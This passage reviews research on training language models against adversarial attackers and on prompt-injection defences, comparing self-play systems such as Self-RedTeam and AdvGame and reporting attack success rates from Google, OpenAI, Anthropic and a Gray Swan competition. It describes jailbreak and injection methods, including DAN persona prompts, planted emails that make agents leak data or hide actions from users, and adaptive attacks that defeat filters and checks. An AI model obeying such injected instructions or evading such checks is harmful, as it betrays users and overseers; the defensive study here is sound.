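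Training can produce this curve because it minimizes only the measured harm, which is the true worst case minus ε_A. The defender can reduce measured harm by lowering the worst case or by raising ε_A, and training rewards both equally. The defender learns whichever is easier, and against a weak attacker it is often easier to make the attacker miss the worst case than to lower it.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, found that accuracy against multi-step attacks could drop to zero within a single pass through the training data, while training against the single-step attack seemed to be going well. Starting each attack from a random point and choosing the step size carefully usually avoided the collapse. With these changes, single-step training reached 45% accuracy against multi-step attacks in six minutes. They also recommended running a small multi-step attack during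 training and stopping if accuracy against it collapses.

A defender can also make the slope useless to an attacker, which researchers call gradient masking. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the slope is zero and the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the image. A slightly larger change can still flip the answer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. New attacks designed around the masking broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

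They also list warning signs: single-step attacks beat multi-step ones, random guessing finds failures that the slope-based attack misses, or attacks with no size limit sometimes fail. A developer can check for all of these without knowing the true worst case.

### How these settings differ from text

In each of these fields, a defender that did well against its training opponent could still do badly against a new one. Several features of the experiments have no equivalent in red-teaming, but not all of these differences make the problem harder for text.

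Robot experiments cap the force of the disturbance, and a simulator predicts what each push will do. The strongest guarantee in ISAACS depends on both the cap and the simulator, and red-teaming has no equivalent of either. However, a language model can always refuse, which gives it a guaranteed safe action that a robot in mid-jump lacks.

In Go, the rules decide who has won, so neither player can benefit from a judge's mistakes. A Go program also has no harmless users to serve, so it gives up nothing by defending itself as well as it can. Its failure to become robust even under these conditions is a discouraging sign for efforts to make language models robust, since they also have to stay helpful. However, a language model can refuse a suspicious request, while a Go program has to keep playing when a position looks suspicious.

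Image attacks use gradients to adjust continuous pixel values, but prompts are made of discrete tokens. A language model that gives every failed attack the same refusal also hides which attempts came closer to succeeding, much as gradient masking does.

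## Experiments that train language models against each other

Five systems from 2025 and 2026 train language models to attack and defend against each other. Their defenders are open-weight models from 2024 with 3 to 14 billion parameters. These are much weaker than today's best models, but they are small enough for researchers to retrain many times to see which parts of a method matter. The earlier Red Teaming Game of Ma and colleagues kept a growing collection of attackers and defenders, whereas the newer systems train one of each.

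### Five ways to set up the game

| System | Attacker and defender | Judge during training | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B or 14B) or Llama 3.1 (8B) model plays both | WildGuard labels | Both roles together |
| AdvGame | Two Qwen2.5 (7B) or Llama 3.1 (8B) models | A larger model picks the better of two outputs | Both models at every step |
| MAGIC | Two Qwen2.5 (7B or 14B) or Llama 3.1 (8B) models | Qwen3Guard labels | Alternating blocks |
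| Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play | One frozen Qwen2.5 model (3B, 7B or 14B) with an adapter for each role | WildGuard labels | Each adapter separately |
| AdvGRPO | Qwen2.5 7B defender, 7B or 14B attacker | GPT-4.1 scores from 0 to 1 | Alternating, 10 steps each |

Liu and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty with β = 0.01 from the Self-RedTeam reward, then rescaled the result separately for attacker and defender. They found this rescaling important when one model learns from opposite rewards. Training on the game alone made their models worse at conversation, so they mixed in supervised training on 30,000 examples with answers written by the original model.

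AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, uses direct preference optimisation. Each model writes two outputs, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen output more likely relative to the other. The paper's stated reason for comparing outputs is that language models are better at choosing between two texts than at scoring one accurately. The training text comes from a copy of each model whose parameters are a running average of the model's recent ones, which smooths out sudden changes.

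In *MAGIC*, the attacker first learns from worked examples of 20 rewriting styles. The attacker and defender then take turns training with GRPO on equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds. In Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, La Malfa and colleagues keep Self-RedTeam's reward and update rule but freeze the model and train only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters equal to 0.9% to 3.3% of the model's size.

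In AdvGRPO, a method from Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attacker earns one reward for harm in the defender's reply and another for writing a coherent prompt that keeps to the objective. The defender earns rewards for safety on harmful requests and for helpfulness on harmless ones. The method rescales each reward before combining them, because a reward that varies little would otherwise barely affect training.

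### Results, and why they are hard to compare

The next table gives each paper's own results for Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training. The first three columns are attack success rates. HarmBench's adversarial set contains attacks generated by earlier methods. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised with tactics collected from real conversations, and DAN prompts instruct the model to adopt a persona without rules. The last column is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that the model answers.

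| System | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8% → 16.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| AdvGame | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% |
| MAGIC | 36.3% → 5.5% | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| Anchored Bipolicy | 23.4% → 15.6% | 89.7% → 75.6% | 61.3% → 38.3% | 99.2% → 98.8% |
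| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

Every system made the model safer on every test. The starting figures describe the same model and should match, but on DAN they range from 33% to 61%. The papers used different judges and settings, so readers can't use the table to rank the systems.

Three of the other papers also tested Self-RedTeam's 7B defender. Its WildJailbreak rate was 41% in AdvGame, 44% in MAGIC and 73% in La Malfa and colleagues' paper. On DAN, Liu and colleagues report a large improvement over the original model, but AdvGame reports none and MAGIC reports a fall of less than half a point.

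Comparisons within one paper are safer to rely on. In AdvGame's main comparison, its Qwen defender beat Self-RedTeam's on all four harmful-prompt benchmarks. MAGIC's 7B defender matched or beat Self-RedTeam's on every harmful-prompt test. In both cases the researchers were testing their own system against a rival. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied their figures for the rival defenders from the AdvGame paper, which used a different judge, so their comparison is weaker.

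### What a trained attacker adds

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders without an attacker. Compared with this training, co-training without the supervised examples lowered the 7B model's WildJailbreak rate from 59.4% to 31.8% and its HarmBench rate from 13.2% to 7.6%. With the supervised examples, co-training lowered the WildJailbreak rate only from 56.6% to 48.9%, and the defender trained alone did very slightly better on HarmBench and DAN. The advantage of co-training was larger for the 14B model, whose WildJailbreak rate fell from 50.5% to 37.2%. Without the supervised examples, co-training took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone.

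The defenders trained alone quickly reached near-perfect safety on their own training prompts but did poorly elsewhere, a clear case of a low measured failure rate alongside a large ε_A. But these defenders saw only the plain seed requests, while the co-trained ones also saw disguised versions. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of an attacker that keeps learning from the benefit of seeing any disguised prompts at all.

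AdvGame's ablation, which changed one part of the method at a time, separates the two better. Its fixed attacker learned to produce prompts in the right format but not to make them more effective.

| AdvGame variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each output separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
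| No parameter averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Holding the attacker fixed roughly doubled the WildJailbreak rate but hardly changed the HarmBench rate. The other two changes worsened the results far more, so most of AdvGame's advantage seems to come from its judge and its stable updates. Continuing to train the attacker also helps, but less.

MAGIC's ablation points the other way on safety.

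| Attacker in MAGIC | Unsafe on WildJailbreak | Harmless WildJailbreak answered | Harmless XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen after its initial training | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Base model, no initial attack training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Here the full method was the least safe on disguised requests, but it answered the largest number of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. An attacker that also disguises harmless requests gives the defender practice in telling them from harmful ones, which may explain why the fully trained defender refuses less. The simpler versions may have looked safer partly because they refused more.

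Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a stronger attacker produced a safer defender. Replacing the 7B attacker with a 14B one lowered the WildJailbreak rate from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the defender also answered fewer harmless prompts (88.8%, down from 95.6%). Across three random seeds of the 14B experiment, the WildJailbreak rate averaged 21.8% (standard deviation 5.4 points) when the attacker was trained beforehand and 32.1% (standard deviation 16.9 points) when it was not. With this much variation, a ten-point difference from a single run of each method would be weak evidence.

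The same experiment compared switching sides after every step with switching after every ten. The WildJailbreak rate was 22.9% when switching every step and 21.8% when switching every ten, while the DAN rate was 28.2% and 22.9%, respectively. These differences are within the variation between seeds. Neither schedule showed instability like the linear game's, though ten steps is a short block.

### Attackers that settle on one tactic

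When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. When they trained the attacker and defender together, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. GPT-4o assigned each attack to one of 35 tactics. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rare ones, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with co-training. A fixed defender never closes the first weakness the attacker finds, so training puts little pressure on the attacker to find another.

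Even 4.6 is a small fraction of the 35 listed tactics, and the list covers only known ones. The attacker facing a fixed defender also stopped keeping to its assignment. It preserved the intent of the seed request only about 60% of the time, so some of its high success came from changing the request.

Co-training doesn't always prevent this narrowing. AdvGRPO's attackers settled on a few ways of framing requests, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is why their defender remained weak on DAN. They tried the entropy bonus, which did little to help, and on-policy entropy-flow optimisation, which kept the choice of words random but left the dominant strategy in place.

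A narrow attacker can still be very successful. The 14B attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained for conversations of up to five turns succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1, and on 82–89% against three models not used in its training. Models that had only had their refusals removed did much worse. One such Llama model succeeded about 14% of the time, so removing refusals isn't enough to make a model a good attacker.

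Other researchers reward variety directly. La Malfa and colleagues describe a curiosity-driven method by Hong and colleagues (2024) that rewards an attacker both for succeeding and for writing prompts unlike its earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues (2024) give the attacker varied goals and use multi-step reinforcement learning, rewarding each new attempt more if it differs from the previous ones. They measure difference with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues build on this work.

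Generative flow networks, the family that includes *Stable-GFlowNet*, are trained to send each prompt in proportion to its reward instead of favouring the single best one. If three prompts succeed 90%, 89% and 10% of the time, a flow network would send them about 48%, 47% and 5% of the time. This keeps the second prompt in use, but a large number of poor prompts can make a good one rare. With a million other prompts that each have a reward of 0.01, the best prompt would come up about once in 11,000 attempts, so the reward has to fall steeply for weak attacks.

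None of these methods lists the strategies that matter. An attacker can earn a novelty reward by changing the story around a request while exploiting the same weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding new strategies instead of new wording, which would help if a judge could recognise a strategy that no one has named. They also suggest giving the attacker several sets of instructions, or training it against several defenders.

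MAGIC gives its attacker variety at the start through the 20 rewriting styles, and reports that the attacker learned to combine them in new ways during training, such as role-play with translation. MAGIC also pitted attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Later attackers found it increasingly hard to make progress, which the paper interprets as an approach to equilibrium. The Go experiments produced a similar pattern when attackers had got stuck, so falling success could have either explanation.

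### One model or two

Self-RedTeam uses the same parameters for the attacker and the defender, and La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens its attacks. An update that improves the defender also changes how the model attacks. To first order, the effect on the attacker's reward depends on the inner product of the two roles' update directions. If the inner product is negative, each role's updates undo part of the other's progress.

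For example, suppose the best direction for the defender is (1, 0) and the best for the attacker is (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is −0.6, and adding them gives a step of (0.4, 0.8). Each role then makes only 40% of the progress it would have made alone. If the directions were perpendicular, neither role would interfere with the other, and if the inner product were positive, each would help the other.

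The argument shows that interference is possible but not how large it is. Self-RedTeam gives the model different instructions for each role, and a large network may learn to keep the two behaviours mostly separate. La Malfa and colleagues leave these instructions out of their formulas. Measuring the inner product throughout training would test the argument directly.

On 100 harmful requests, attackers trained with separate adapters succeeded against Self-RedTeam's defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B. Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded against the adapter-trained defenders 6% of the time at both sizes. This gap could come from the attackers or the defenders, but a second test with the original Qwen models as common opponents showed that the adapter-trained attackers were stronger. They succeeded 35% of the time at 3B and 24% at 7B, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers.

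Their attacks were also much longer, averaging about 233 and 251 tokens against 59 and 90, and La Malfa and colleagues think that length and varied wording explain much of the attacks' success. The comparison also changes two things at once, because Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play both separates the roles and replaces full training with adapters. A fairer test would compare separate adapters for each role with a single adapter shared by both.

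Better attackers didn't consistently produce better defenders. At 3B parameters, the adapter method beat Self-RedTeam on all seven harmful-prompt scores. At 14B, Self-RedTeam was ahead on five of the seven, including HarmBench (5.6% against 9.3%) and WildJailbreak (66.1% against 70.6%). If gradient conflict were the main obstacle, the adapter method should win at every size because it removes that conflict. Larger models may have enough capacity to separate the attacker and defender roles, or small adapters may limit how much a larger defender can learn.

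One variant of AdvGame trains separate models with GRPO on scores, which makes it the version closest to Self-RedTeam. Its WildJailbreak rate was 22.3%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam, but its HarmBench rate was only slightly lower (14.9% against 16.8%). The variant also uses a different judge and a game that isn't zero-sum, so the comparison doesn't show that using separate models caused the improvement.

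*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* gives a simpler reason for using two models. A model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is already unsafe to release. With separate models, the developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private. This advantage holds whether or not the gradients conflict.

### Training on short attacks to resist long ones

A defender will face attacks that its training didn't include. When a new attack is a longer version of an old one, length is a natural measure of the difference. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for attacks that add a suffix to a harmful request. The training uses GCG, an algorithm that searches for an effective suffix using the model's gradients. Longer suffixes are more powerful but take longer to find.

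They prove a result for a much simpler model, a one-layer linear transformer that reads N worked examples and predicts a number. An attacker adds further examples and shifts each by at most a fixed distance. If training uses M_train altered examples and the test uses M_test, one term in the bound on the error is proportional to

N² × M_test² / M_train⁴

Quadrupling the attack length multiplies the numerator by 16, and doubling the training length multiplies the denominator by 16. Training length therefore only needs to grow with the square root of attack length to keep this term from growing.

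Long training is still better than short training. Against 100 altered examples, training on 10 makes a term in the formula 10,000 times as large as training on 100 does. The formula is only an upper bound, so the actual errors may differ much less.

Fu and colleagues then trained five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For every model, the success of GCG attacks rose with √M_test / M_train, where M_test is the suffix length in the attack and M_train is the length in training, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30%. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

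The pattern was weaker for other methods of finding suffixes. On Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.26 for one alternative method and zero for another. Two more methods almost never succeeded after training, which left little variation to explain. Training therefore protected against some attacks other than GCG, but the square-root rule didn't hold reliably for them.

The limit is clearer with PAIR, a method in which a language model rewrites a request in ordinary language, reads the target's reply and tries again. Training on suffixes of 5 tokens cut PAIR's success rate against Vicuna 7B from 84% to 53%. Training on longer suffixes gave rates between 42% and 55%, with 55% at the longest. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 71% to 20% and then stayed between 17% and 26%. Each figure comes from 100 requests, so changes of a few points mean little.

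Within one family of attacks, suffix length is somewhat like the size of a disturbance in control theory, and protection against small disturbances extends to larger ones. Rewording the request is a different kind of attack that doesn't correspond to any suffix length.

### Attacks outside the training game

The AdvGame paper tested its defender with four attacks, which either adapt to the target or, in the last column, come from a trained attacker. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once. The trained attacker had ten tries at each request and was counted as successful if any of them worked.

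| Qwen2.5-7B defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's own attacker succeeded against its defender on 11.3% of requests, and GCG succeeded on 25.3%. Even with ten tries, the trained attacker missed failures on at least 14% of the requests, so its ε_A on this benchmark, measured against all possible prompts, is at least about 0.14.

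AdvGame targets readable attacks, and GCG's suffixes are usually unreadable, so this isn't a failure by the method's own aim. GCG also uses the defender's gradients, which an outsider can't obtain from a model available only through a service. PAIR and TAP do produce readable attacks, and neither did better than the trained attacker. This is some evidence that the attacker searched the space of readable attacks well.

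MAGIC's tests included stronger readable attacks. Its 7B defender gave an unsafe reply to 13.4% of unmodified HarmBench requests, 25.3% under PAIR and 54.7% under AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method that does not use gradients. In multi-turn conversations, where an attack counted as successful if any of ten strategies worked, the success rate fell only from 94.9% for the original model to 85.4% for the defender.

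Liu and colleagues found something similar with the same multi-turn method, X-Teaming. The attack's success rate against their 7B defender fell from 88% to 80% (44 to 40 of the 50 requests), too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Against the 3B defender, it fell further, from 88% to 62%. Each round of Self-RedTeam's training has only one prompt and one reply, so the defender isn't trained against attackers that build up to a request gradually.

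Success rates under PAIR need careful interpretation for another reason. PAIR's success rate against Self-RedTeam's 7B defender was 18.5% in Self-RedTeam's own paper and 37.2% in AdvGame's. The original model's scores suggest that this gap has an explanation other than independent testing exposing twice as many failures.

| Tests reported by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
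| Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | 39% |
| *MAGIC* | 44.4% | 31.9% | 28% |
| *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | 45.0% | 37.2% | 17% |

The untrained model also did much worse in the two later papers, so most of the difference comes from the tests. Liu and colleagues took PAIR from the HarmBench toolkit, as did the AdvGame paper. MAGIC used another toolkit, with GPT-4o as judge. Results from PAIR also depend on the model that writes the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge's threshold. Self-RedTeam helped in all three tests, but the size of the improvement varied by more than a factor of two.

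### Judges, refusals and averages

MAGIC uses Qwen3Guard both to train its defender and to score most of its tests. On unmodified HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard rated 25.0% of the original 7B model's replies as unsafe, compared with 1.9% after training. In a separate test with GPT-4o as judge, the rates were 25.6% and 13.4%. The two judges gave similar rates for the original model but not for the trained one, as would be expected if the defender had learned to produce replies that Qwen3Guard in particular rates as safe.

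That can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam's defender was trained with WildGuard and its rate also rose, from 4.7% with Qwen3Guard to 19.4% with GPT-4o. Both forms of training may produce borderline replies that guard models accept but GPT-4o rejects, or the second toolkit's settings may make failures more likely after training.

Liu and colleagues trained a defender with Qwen3Guard in place of WildGuard, and it did better than the original version on eight of 11 safety measures, including several that WildGuard scored. Their defenders also improved under judges not used in training. Together, these results suggest that the defenders did not simply overfit to one judge.

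When the judge in AdvGame's experiment scored each output on its own, the validation rewards looked better for both players, but the defender's HarmBench rate was three times as high. A developer watching only the reward would therefore have preferred the worse defender. AdvGame suggests that both models may have learned to exploit the scores.

A defender can also lower its attack success rate by refusing more prompts, including harmless ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Self-RedTeam without hidden reasoning had a WildJailbreak attack success rate of 2.4%, but it answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts. AdvGame's Llama defender answered 69.9% of them, down from 98.8% for the original model.

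Two common tests of over-refusal, XSTest and the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, often disagree, so a developer who used only one could miss that a model refuses almost all the harmless prompts in the other. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that AdvGame's Llama defender answered rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. LLM-LAT, an existing defence that Liu and colleagues tested on the same model, answered 82.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts but only 0.4% of those in XSTest. MAGIC's version with no attacker answered 49.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts and 99.6% of those in XSTest.

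Averages over benchmarks hide other differences. For Self-RedTeam's 14B defender, the success rate of plain requests in one test fell from 2.2% to zero, a 100% improvement. The success rate of disguised requests in WildJailbreak fell from 74.2% to 37.2%, a 50% improvement. Averaging these percentage improvements gives more weight to the 2.2-point drop than to the 37-point drop.

An average over requests doesn't describe the worst case either. A 5% rate of unsafe replies could mean that every request has a 5% chance of getting one, or that 5% of requests always get one and the rest never do. Repeating each request many times and reporting the highest failure rates would distinguish these cases, but only for requests in the benchmark.

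## Evidence from deployed and independently attacked systems

The researchers who built the co-trained defenders also ran most of the tests on them. Such tests often don't let the attacker study the finished defence before choosing an attack, as an outside attacker can. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave attackers this advantage against 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

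The title refers to the order of play. When a developer tests a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, the attacker commits first. After release, the defender has already committed and the attacker can respond. In the role-play and cipher game, moving second doubled the attacker's success rate when neither side randomised.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues tested four kinds of defence:

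- Prompting defences add instructions. Spotlighting, for example, marks off trusted text and tells the model to rely on it.
- Training defences, such as MetaSecAlign, fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters, such as PIGuard, use a separate classifier to block suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON runs each task a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same actions again, the instructions probably came from the material it was reading.

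They matched the attack to the defence. One attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which read the method section of the paper describing the defence and had five tries per session. Another attack used a language model to repeatedly rewrite the most promising prompts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. The table compares the search over prompts with a standard attack template on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads text containing injected instructions.

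| Defence | Model | Standard template | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |

Another of the 12, Data Sentinel, is closer to a co-trained defender. Its developers trained the detector with a minimax objective to make it sensitive to attacks that adapt to it. The reinforcement-learning attacker still got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Training this detector against one adversary therefore didn't protect it from a different adversary.

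Because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work in each case, the results show that these defences can fail, but not which are stronger. The search tests also left out systems that plan their actions before reading untrusted text, such as the interpreter design of Debenedetti and colleagues, because the attack could not succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. The 12 defences therefore don't represent every approach, and the results aren't evidence against defences that restrict what an attack can do.

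### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its own models. In these indirect prompt injections, the attacker plants instructions in an email or a calendar invitation, and succeeds if Gemini sends the user's private information to the attacker. The attacker can query the model, and two of the three attack methods also use its output probabilities. The attacker doesn't know that information or the user's conversation, so one prompt has to work across many conversations.

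Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks generated by this system, then ran new attacks against it. The table shows the success rate of the best prompt on unseen conversations when the target was a passport number. The number of queries needed to find that prompt is in brackets.

| Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% (2,700) | 53.6% (2,160) |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) |
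| Email, beam search | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% |

TAP and the actor-critic method write ordinary language, while beam search adds random tokens. The average success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but most of that drop came from beam search. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and TAP remained almost as effective as before on the calendar tool.

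Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested by replaying old attacks. A set of 1,799 prompts prepared against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this test alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness.

Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always make the attack stronger. In 8 of 24 comparisons on Gemini 2.0, prompts prepared against the undefended model succeeded more often than prompts prepared against the defended one. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attacker's search a poor signal while remaining vulnerable, much like gradient masking in image classifiers. Developers therefore need to test with both kinds of prompt and report the higher attack success rate.

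Google doesn't claim that Gemini 2.5 is immune, and recommends several layers of defence. Following the retrieved text with a warning not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%, but the same warning could stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to. The tests covered only the core model, without the safeguards around it in Google's products.

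### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacker sees the agent's actions and private reasoning before trying again. Because that reasoning is hidden from outsiders, OpenAI hopes to find attacks before outsiders do. In one example, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

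OpenAI used such attacks to train a new version of the agent, but did not publish success rates or the number of attempts. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

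*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later OpenAI attacker in more detail. This attacker started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The attacker can change one tool result or a few unprotected files, and can query the defender only a limited number of times. It sometimes sees the defender's full response and token probabilities.

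In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as attackers did in some of the academic systems. Training against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, rewarded it for finding each one's weakness. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against another. Later versions of the attacker were also better against almost every earlier defender, with little sign of the cycling that can undermine this kind of training.

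OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, where the user's own message tries to override higher-priority instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded more often, with an average success rate of 3.77%.

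These figures come from tests against the attacker that supplied the training data. Wallace and colleagues also held out of training the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each domain, and every coding task. On these held-out indirect injections, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every set and 89% in the best one. The results overstate the danger in ordinary use, because Wallace and colleagues picked attacks that had worked before and because scoring errors keep any model from reaching 100%. But they still show much weaker protection outside the training set than the headline figures suggest. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and note that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and long conversations.

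OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, shows a further improvement, with the success rate of indirect injections falling from 3.77% to 0.21% per query. For jailbreaks, OpenAI used attackers that had played no part in training and could adapt over several turns. It counted the defender as successful only if all n attempts failed, which is closer to a worst-case measure. Astra also did better than earlier models here. OpenAI calls Astra its most robust model to date, but that comparison with earlier models doesn't bound what a new attacker could do.

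### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system cards show that attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker gets more attempts. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) cites the Claude Opus 4.6 card on attacks against an agent that operates a computer. The success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attack would succeed within 200 attempts in almost every scenario. In about a fifth of scenarios, none did, so some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

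Later models did better on some tests. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, which runs public attack competitions, but that its resistance to attacks on agents was broadly comparable to that of two predecessors. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the same card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later card, reports further improvement against indirect injection.

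### People and automated attackers on the same tasks

Gray Swan ran a large public competition with AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants saw the conversation and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide the action from the user.

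Average success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on other models, those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the replayed attacks that had succeeded against the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker that trains only against weak defenders may therefore learn little that works on strong ones.

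The organisers didn't enter an automated attacker, but two other studies compare people with automated methods. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human participants and an automated search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. But the human result pools many people's attempts, and the search ran only once on each combination. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search did.

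OpenAI later reported the opposite result on a copy of the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The human figure is probably an average over individual attacks, because participants in the original competition broke every model on at least 35% of scenarios. If so, pooling the human attacks would give a figure above 13%, though perhaps still below 84%.

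Practice against the defender also helped the automated attackers. GPT-5.5, with no special training, roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could query the defender first. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios and kinds of attack that it doesn't generate.

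### What the percentages measure

| Measure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | People against Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | People against Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% |
| Success within 200 attempts | Automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 using a computer | 78.6% |
| Success of the best prompt found | TAP against Gemini 2.5, calendar | 94.6% |
| Median queries to first success | Search against Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 13 |

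The first two rows describe the same attacks on the same model. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet people eventually broke 13 of the 37 scenarios.

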